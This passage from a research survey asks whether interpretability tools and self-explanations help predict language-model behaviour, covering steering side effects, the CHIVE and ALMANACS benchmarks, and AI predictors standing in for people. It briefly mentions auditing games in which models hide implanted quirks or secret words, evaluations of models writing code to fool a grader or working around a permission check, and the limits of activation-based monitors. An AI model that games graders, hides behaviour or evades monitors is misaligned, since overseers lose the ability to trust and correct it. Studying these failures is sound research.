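| GPT-2-small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.486 and 4.010 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.682 and 0.707 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.433 and 0.450 | Collateral spread |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.209 and 0.281 | Collateral spread |

The predictions were useful in every model, but for different purposes. In Llama, changing features that the method predicted would be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer other features for the same effect, compared with only 4% fewer in Gemma. GPT-2's result for collateral spread is less certain than its result for stability, because it is not statistically significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Each group had only 25 to 32 features.

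The most informative statistic also differed between models. In GPT-2 it was how closely similar features crowd the feature's direction, while in Gemma it was the size of the feature's encoder weights. A user who learned that crowded features cause side effects in one model could not assume that they do in another.

Stability was low in the two larger models, at about 0.2 even for the features predicted to be clean. This agrees with Hoang and colleagues' finding that effects vary with context. It also means that a user could learn from such a forecast that a feature is likely to disturb few others, but not what it will make the model write. Similarly, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the geometry of a feature in Qwen3-8B helped predict whether steering would work at all, but not which of the responsive features would need stronger steering.

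### From familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones

Most users want to predict how a model will respond to a new prompt, not what happens when someone changes its activations. Two studies from 2025 tested whether knowing how a model works internally on familiar inputs helps predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones. Both found that it does, but they differ on whether the knowledge has to be causal.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to judge whether strings of parentheses were valid. The training data fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing parenthesis must also come after the opening one it matches. The string `(())` is valid under both rules, but `())(` is valid only under the counting rule.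 The training data included no strings like `())(`, so nearly perfect scores on familiar strings did not show which rule a model had learned.

The researchers examined the models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. On familiar strings, some heads distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models with such heads were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings.

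The researchers then disabled these patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. With one type of head, the models followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if those heads helped to apply it. With the other, more common type, the models followed the rule more often, so those heads had been hindering its use even though their presence predicted it. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned statements into questions, a similar pattern again predicted which rule a model would use, but disabling it made almost no difference.

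In the same experiment, spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%, but had large effects on new ones. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Someone who had tried the intervention only on familiar strings might have wrongly concluded that these attention patterns hardly mattered.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts, which requires the model to check whether the price is above the lower amount and below the upper one. They located the activations that carry the results of these two checks by copying activations from one prompt to another and seeing whether the answer changed accordingly.

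To predict whether the model's answer to a new prompt was right, the researchers copied the same part of its activations on that prompt into familiar prompts that it had answered correctly. If the model then gave the answers that the mechanism implies, it had probably worked out the intermediate results for the new prompt properly, so the method predicted that its answer to that prompt was right. The table compares this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations at the end of the prompt without regard to what they cause. The figures are AUCs, where guessing scores 0.5.

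| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe | Transplanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, with a different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which of two people receives something, with names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| MMLU exam questions, with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

Transplanting was best in 8 of 10 such tests. But on familiar price questions, the probe had reached 0.955, against 0.907 for transplanting. The probe lost this advantage when the currency changed, presumably because it had relied on something that only happened to accompany correct answers. The gain from transplanting was smaller on MMLU, which covers many subjects and for which the researchers knew only part of the mechanism.

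Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The parentheses models are a counterexample, since heads that worked against the nesting rule still predicted it. Li and colleagues instead conclude that a pattern can be worth knowing solely because it helps predict behaviour.

Much of the disagreement may arise because the researchers predicted different things. Li and colleagues compared many models and predicted which rule each had learned. A head that is a by-product of learning the nesting rule can identify the models that learned it. Huang and colleagues predicted which of a single model's answers were right, and a by-product may stop accompanying right answers when the inputs change. Their method also needs the model's activations on the new prompt, whereas Li and colleagues used only familiar strings. Li and colleagues' method is closer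 to what a person does in a held-out test, but they tested it on tiny models and needed hundreds of them for comparison.

### What a reader can predict from a label

None of these studies tested human readers, so any conclusion about people using an interface is an inference. The table lists predictions a person might make from a label and the evidence that would justify each.

| Prediction | Evidence needed |
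|---|---|
| The feature will be active on a new passage about the concept | A label that has passed a test on new passages |
| Amplifying the feature will make the model write about the concept | An output score or samples of steered text |
| Stronger steering will produce more of the same effect | Results at several strengths |
| Steering will have the same effect in a different prompt | Results from many prompts |
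| Removing the feature will stop the behaviour | The result of removing it, alone and with related features |

An ordinary label supports only the prediction in the first row. For example, if a feature in Gemma is labeled "a range between a minimum and a maximum", a reader could reasonably expect it to be active when the parameters of `randomNum` are `upper` and `lower`. But the label gives no good reason to think that switching the feature off would correct Gemma's answer.

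The feature might still help people predict Gemma's errors. If it had been active on earlier scripts whenever Gemma got the range wrong, its activity on a new script would be a warning, whether or not it caused the errors. Li and colleagues' results show that such a warning can work, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that it may fail on scripts unlike the earlier ones.

Other researchers have tested sparse autoencoders with AI predictors, but the work on input and output features suggests an experiment with people. One group would see only ordinary labels, such as "contact" and "long". A second group would also see what amplifying each feature produced ("lenses" and "term"). Both would then predict the effect of amplifying "primary". If the second group answered "school" more often, and did equally well with other new features, it would have learned to predict what steering does from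 a feature's label.

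## Tests that replace the human predictor with an AI

Experiments with human readers are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model make the predictions instead. It can answer thousands of questions in a day, and researchers can repeat the whole test whenever they change a tool. Because the model doesn't remember earlier questions, researchers can also give it the same question with and without an explanation, knowing that any improvement didn't come from practice.

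### An early benchmark

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built *ALMANACS*, an early benchmark that uses an AI in place of the human predictor. To check it, they had ten people spend 40 hours each predicting answers to a total of 1,848 prompts. At that rate, people would need nearly 20,000 hours to cover all 18,000 test questions five times, once with each of the four kinds of explanation and once with none.

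The model under study answers yes-or-no questions about unusual situations on twelve topics, such as hiring and moral dilemmas. The questions have no right answer, so a predictor can't succeed just by solving them. GPT-4, the predictor, saw ten of the model's answers to similar questions and estimated the probability that the model would say "yes" to a new one. The ten examples came with explanations but the new question did not, much as in a human test with the display removed.

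If the model's real probability of saying "yes" is *y* and the prediction is *p*, the error is:

*y* ln(*y*/*p*) + (1 − *y*) ln((1 − *y*)/(1 − *p*))

A perfect prediction scores 0. Predicting 60% when the real figure is 80% gives an error of 0.09, which is close to the average errors GPT-4 made on two small open models:

| Explanation in the examples | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
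| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own written reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Words ranked by the model's attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Words ranked by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No explanation method reliably led to better predictions than giving no explanation. GPT-4 could use a good explanation, however. When it predicted the outputs of an artificial model with five known weights, a vague description of the weights cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact numbers cut it to 0.16.

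The human predictors showed no clear overall gain either. Written reasoning and ranked words did help them predict hiring decisions, but GPT-4 did equally well on that task without help. GPT-4 was also more accurate than the people on almost every task. Both models under study are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Finding odd behaviour and testing its causes

The questions in *ALMANACS* came from templates. Karvonen and colleagues wanted behaviour that turns up in ordinary use, with causes that nobody knew in advance. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), is the one that found the `randomNum` mistake. It has four steps:

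1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. A behaviour goes forward if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of the answers. Opus also writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour.
3. Opus tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, and the target model answers each edited version 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the same yes/no question to every answer, which gives a rate for each version.
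4. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. Only investigations with an average score of at least 8 remain.

Each investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models. Investigations found that one model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline, apparently because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When "hooked on being" became "love being", the story remained a comedy. Another model replaced the user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB. It did the same in other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript.

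Each investigation supplies up to two edits that mattered and two that did not. Each edit is turned into a claim that it changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. As described earlier, the claim counts as true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15. Changes in between are too ambiguous to use, such as when renaming Gemma's parameters `upper` and `lower` reduced its error rate from about 87% to 57%. A behaviour that occurs less than half the time can't fall by 50 points, so it can appear in a true claim only if an edit makes it much more common.

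### Predicting the edits with and without tools

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. This transcript-only condition is the no-tool baseline. In the other conditions, Opus could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations. Opus chose a stretch of the conversation and asked whatever it liked.
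- A natural-language autoencoder gave a written description of the activation at each token Opus selected, for up to 32 tokens per call.
- A sparse autoencoder gave the 15 most active features at each selected token, with their labels, again for up to 32 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The AUC here is the chance that a true claim receives a higher probability than a false one.

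| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two lowered Gemini's considerably. When Opus was allowed more or fewer calls, or more or fewer tokens per call, its AUC differed from the baseline by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The tools also did not help predict a second target model, Qwen3-8B, even when it wrote out its reasoning first.

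The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the claims whose edit mattered and 10% of those whose edit did not. More than four in five of these changes were towards "no effect". Its accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. Across all claims, its accuracy was about 73% without the tool and 72% with it.

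### A missing link between cause and effect

The descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but almost never connected them. An AI judge found an explicit causal statement for only three (0.6%) of 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour. Searching the descriptions of every token raised the figure only to 1.2%, so Opus's choice of tokens was not the only reason it was low.

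The judge found at least one weaker hint for 47% of the claims whose edit mattered, but also for 30% of those whose edit did not. Sorting the claims by these hints alone gave an AUC of 0.60. Most of what the hints contained was already visible in the conversation, so adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUC by only 0.001.

In one failure, the autoencoder's descriptions were reasonable but pointed to the wrong cause. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. When the researchers changed that default, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc". But xQc is a famous streamer, and the descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers. The predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a well-known name and that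 the default was irrelevant. Its probability for the true claim fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

In another case, the predictor used what the descriptions left out. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added a requirement that the chatbot reply in natural language. Nothing in the descriptions distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor inferred that the added requirement wouldn't change Gemma's recommendation. It lowered its probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.25, and the recommendation stayed the same.

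### Why the tools do better on implanted behaviours

AI agents have had more success with the same kinds of tools in auditing games. In these games, researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, as they did for the human teams described earlier, and an agent tries to find it. Karvonen and colleagues cite several such tests in which tools clearly helped agents, including AuditBench, a 2026 collection of models with hidden behaviours.

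They think the difference comes from how the quirk gets into the model. Narrow fine-tuning, which is extra training on many examples of one behaviour, tends to leave a concept active even when it is irrelevant to the conversation. In one game, a model has learned to keep a word secret. An agent can find the word by reading which concepts are active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and picking out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. The agent doesn't need to know what causes the model's behaviour.

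An agent has no such anomaly to find in the "xqc" case. The cause is somewhere among hundreds of words in the prompt, and the agent has to work out which ones matter. Success in an auditing game can also depend on how the researchers trained the quirk, which is another reason not to expect the same uplift on natural behaviour.

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses rather than a way to test them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped explain a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The team described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models that could not have seen the published answers. The models included the right cause among their first three guesses in 60% to 100%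 of attempts. This weakens the defence, but there were only four cases, and the team knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions.

### From the test to real investigations

CHIVE mostly finds simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. In their August 2026 summary, Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic's safety evaluations use these tools on more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent sophisticated behaviour more distinctly, which would make it easier for the tools to detect.

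Those evaluations also tend to test claims about what a model believed rather than predictions about what an edit would do. An investigator might report that a model believed its workaround for a permission check was legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it not believed that, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues think that causal claims based on these tools' outputs "should only be treated as suggestive evidence", and that investigators should ideally confirm them by changing the prompt or the activations.

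The experiment covered only tools that read activations. The missing causal information might be in the model's weights, or in the activations but beyond what current tools can extract. The result therefore provides little evidence about steering, or about methods that trace a computation from one step to the next.

Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable, because they give evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain. According to Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), the company now uses tools that turn activations into text as the basis for monitors on its deployed models, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

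### Self-explanations that helped

Mayne and colleagues found that a more easily obtained source of information, the model's own explanation of its answer, clearly improved predictions. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes/no judgements about short descriptions. In one task, the model judged whether a patient has heart disease from their age, sex, blood pressure and a few other facts. Five AI predictors saw the model's answer for one patient and predicted its answer for another. The second patient differed in at most two respects and came from the same dataset, which avoided the odd or impossible cases that artificial edits can produce.

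The predictors were right about Gemma 3 27B 71.0% of the time without explanations and 81.1% of the time with them. The explanations therefore closed 35% of the gap to a perfect score, a share that Mayne and colleagues call the normalized simulatability gain. It ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B.

No explanation could have brought the gain to 100%, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, argues that researchers testing self-explanations should not treat the output of a single run as definitive. Mayne and colleagues' main results rely on single runs, but they also ran two of the models repeatedly. A predictor that always named the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 91% for Gemma 3 27B and 78% for Qwen3-32B, so randomness explains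 only a minority of the missed predictions.

The gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the women were in the car's path instead, it swerved into the men. For most of the models the paper lists, 6% to 9% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For the smallest models, the figure was 13% to 15%.

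### Where the gain comes from

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations help predict its behavior because the model has access to its own reasoning, or because any sensible explanation of the answer would help. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain in prediction fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Self-explanations helped more in all five model families, but explanations from other models provided roughly 90% of the benefit.

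Some of the gain also came from predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer had stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. If two thirds of the answers stayed the same, that improvement alone would account for at least three quarters of each predictor's gain in accuracy. Telling predictors how often answers change might have had much of the same effect.

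The three weaker predictors improved by 11 to 12 percentage points, but the two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, improved by only about 5. None of the five was among the best models even when the study came out.

### Why the results are compatible

Like activation tools, self-explanations can fail to help. Karvonen and colleagues also tested self-explanations on CHIVE's claims. They asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did, and gave the replies to five predictors ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The explanations didn't improve the predictions. Some of those predictors were weak, so predictor strength can't fully explain the lack of improvement.

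The tasks probably account for more of the difference. A patient's record contains a handful of facts, so a reader can learn a lot about which ones matter from an explanation that mentions two or three. A conversation in CHIVE may be longer than a thousand tokens, and the cause of the model's behaviour may be one phrase or a default setting. The behaviours in CHIVE are also ones that an AI screener found surprising, so a plausible explanation is less likely to be correct.

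Karvonen and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models on explanations from earlier investigations. The new explanations were specific and confidently worded, but often wrong. They helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which already predicted well from the transcript.

Training a model on the yes/no claims worked better, and the trained models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did. But a different model trained on the same claims did equally well, so the experiment gave no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behavior. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage from self-knowledge. Both results could be right if this advantage is easier to detect in simple tasks.

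### Predictors that bypass the explanation

A predictor can also succeed without using the explanation. Poché and colleagues tested this most clearly, in September 2026. Their predictors had to predict how a classifier had labelled a text, for example by the emotion it expressed or the profession of the person it described. They often scored well when given the category names but no explanation, presumably by classifying the text themselves.

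Other results support the same conclusion. On film reviews, predictions matched the correct label nearly 100% of the time, whatever else the prompt contained. In a task about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "scholarship" and "professor". The average score was 0.712 with either explanation. Explicitly telling the predictors to imitate the classifier generally made them worse at it.

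Hiding the category names is a flawed remedy because it rewards explanations for revealing them. If the categories are called "Class 0" and "Class 1", a predictor has to learn what they mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues added a method that deliberately gave no information about how the classifier worked. It explained each prediction by naming the category, so a text in "Class 0" got the explanation "surgeon". This method beat every other concept-based method they tried.

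They recommend including a baseline like this in any test with hidden names, and using several predictors. Three of their four predictors predicted slightly better with explanations, while Llama-3.1-8B did worse. The gains were clearest on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where a predictor can't rely on its own answer. All four predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones may behave differently.

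CHIVE is less open to this bypass, because knowing the right answer doesn't help much in predicting what will change a peculiar answer. In Mayne and colleagues' medical tasks, a predictor could make its own diagnosis with or without the explanation, which would raise the baseline and leave less for the explanation to add.

### Highlights compared with written reasoning

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares highlighted inputs with written explanations in a single test. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. For the highlighting method, the researchers removed or altered parts of each passage to see which affected the answer, then put the result into a sentence. The figures are changes in the percentage of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

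| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Highlighted evidence, reworded by an AI | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Single words barely helped the AI predictor, much as LIME's highlighted words barely helped people reading reviews. Explanations reworded into smoother prose did far worse than a plain template that quoted the most important sentence.

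The large gain from step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. In one of the paper's examples, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The predictor saw reasoning that said the passage did not mention that office, which almost gives the answer. Such help improves predictions without revealing much about why the model answers as it does.

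### Can an AI stand in for a person?

In an online summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say their measure tests whether explanations "help people predict" a model's behaviour, but every predictor was an AI. The direct comparisons between AI predictors and people are not encouraging. In Hong and Roth's study, AI judges matched individual people's predictions only about 60% of the time. In Mills and colleagues' check, explanations helped people on hiring questions but did not help GPT-4.

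An AI predictor may also start with different biases from a person's. The AI predictors used by Mayne and colleagues predicted too often that the model's answer would change, whereas people who have seen one answer may expect to see it again. An explanation that corrects the AI's bias would then help a person less.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges in place of non-expert readers. The judges estimated how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was. They already had the forecasting model's inputs, feature weights and average error. Adding a written explanation changed their accuracy from 41.7% to 39.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations didn't improve accuracy on four other tasks either. The judges reported more confidence when they had more to read, even when the text was uninformative.

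That resembles what Hong and Roth found in people, who became more confident without becoming more accurate. But it is weak evidence about human readers, because an AI's stated confidence is just generated text. The forecasting test was also poor. Always choosing the most common of the four error sizes would have scored 48%, more than the judges scored in any condition.

Conclusions about what an explanation contains are safer to apply to people than conclusions about how much it helps. If the natural-language autoencoder's output almost never includes an explicit cause, a person reading it will usually have to infer the cause. Likewise, when GPT-5.2's answers stop following its stated principle once the sexes are reversed, a person who takes the principle at face value will make the same wrong prediction as the AI predictor did.

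CHIVE's main result is harder to extend to people. The tools failed to help Opus largely because their outputs repeated details Opus had already identified in the conversation. A person skimming a thousand tokens of code might miss such a detail, so a description that repeated it could be useful. But the autoencoder's descriptions might also make people's predictions worse, as they did for Gemini, whose AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.65. The size of any gain is just as uncertain. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, self-explanations improved the AI predictors' accuracy by up to 11 points on average. Hong and Roth's participants gained about 2 points, but on different questions and with explanations from an older model.

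Karvonen and colleagues have released their claims and the measured outcomes, so other researchers could repeat the test with people. They could select a few hundred claims with short conversations, show every participant the conversations, and give only half the participants the autoencoder's descriptions. Comparing the participants' answers with Opus's answers to the same claims would show how closely an AI predictor's gains and losses match a person's.
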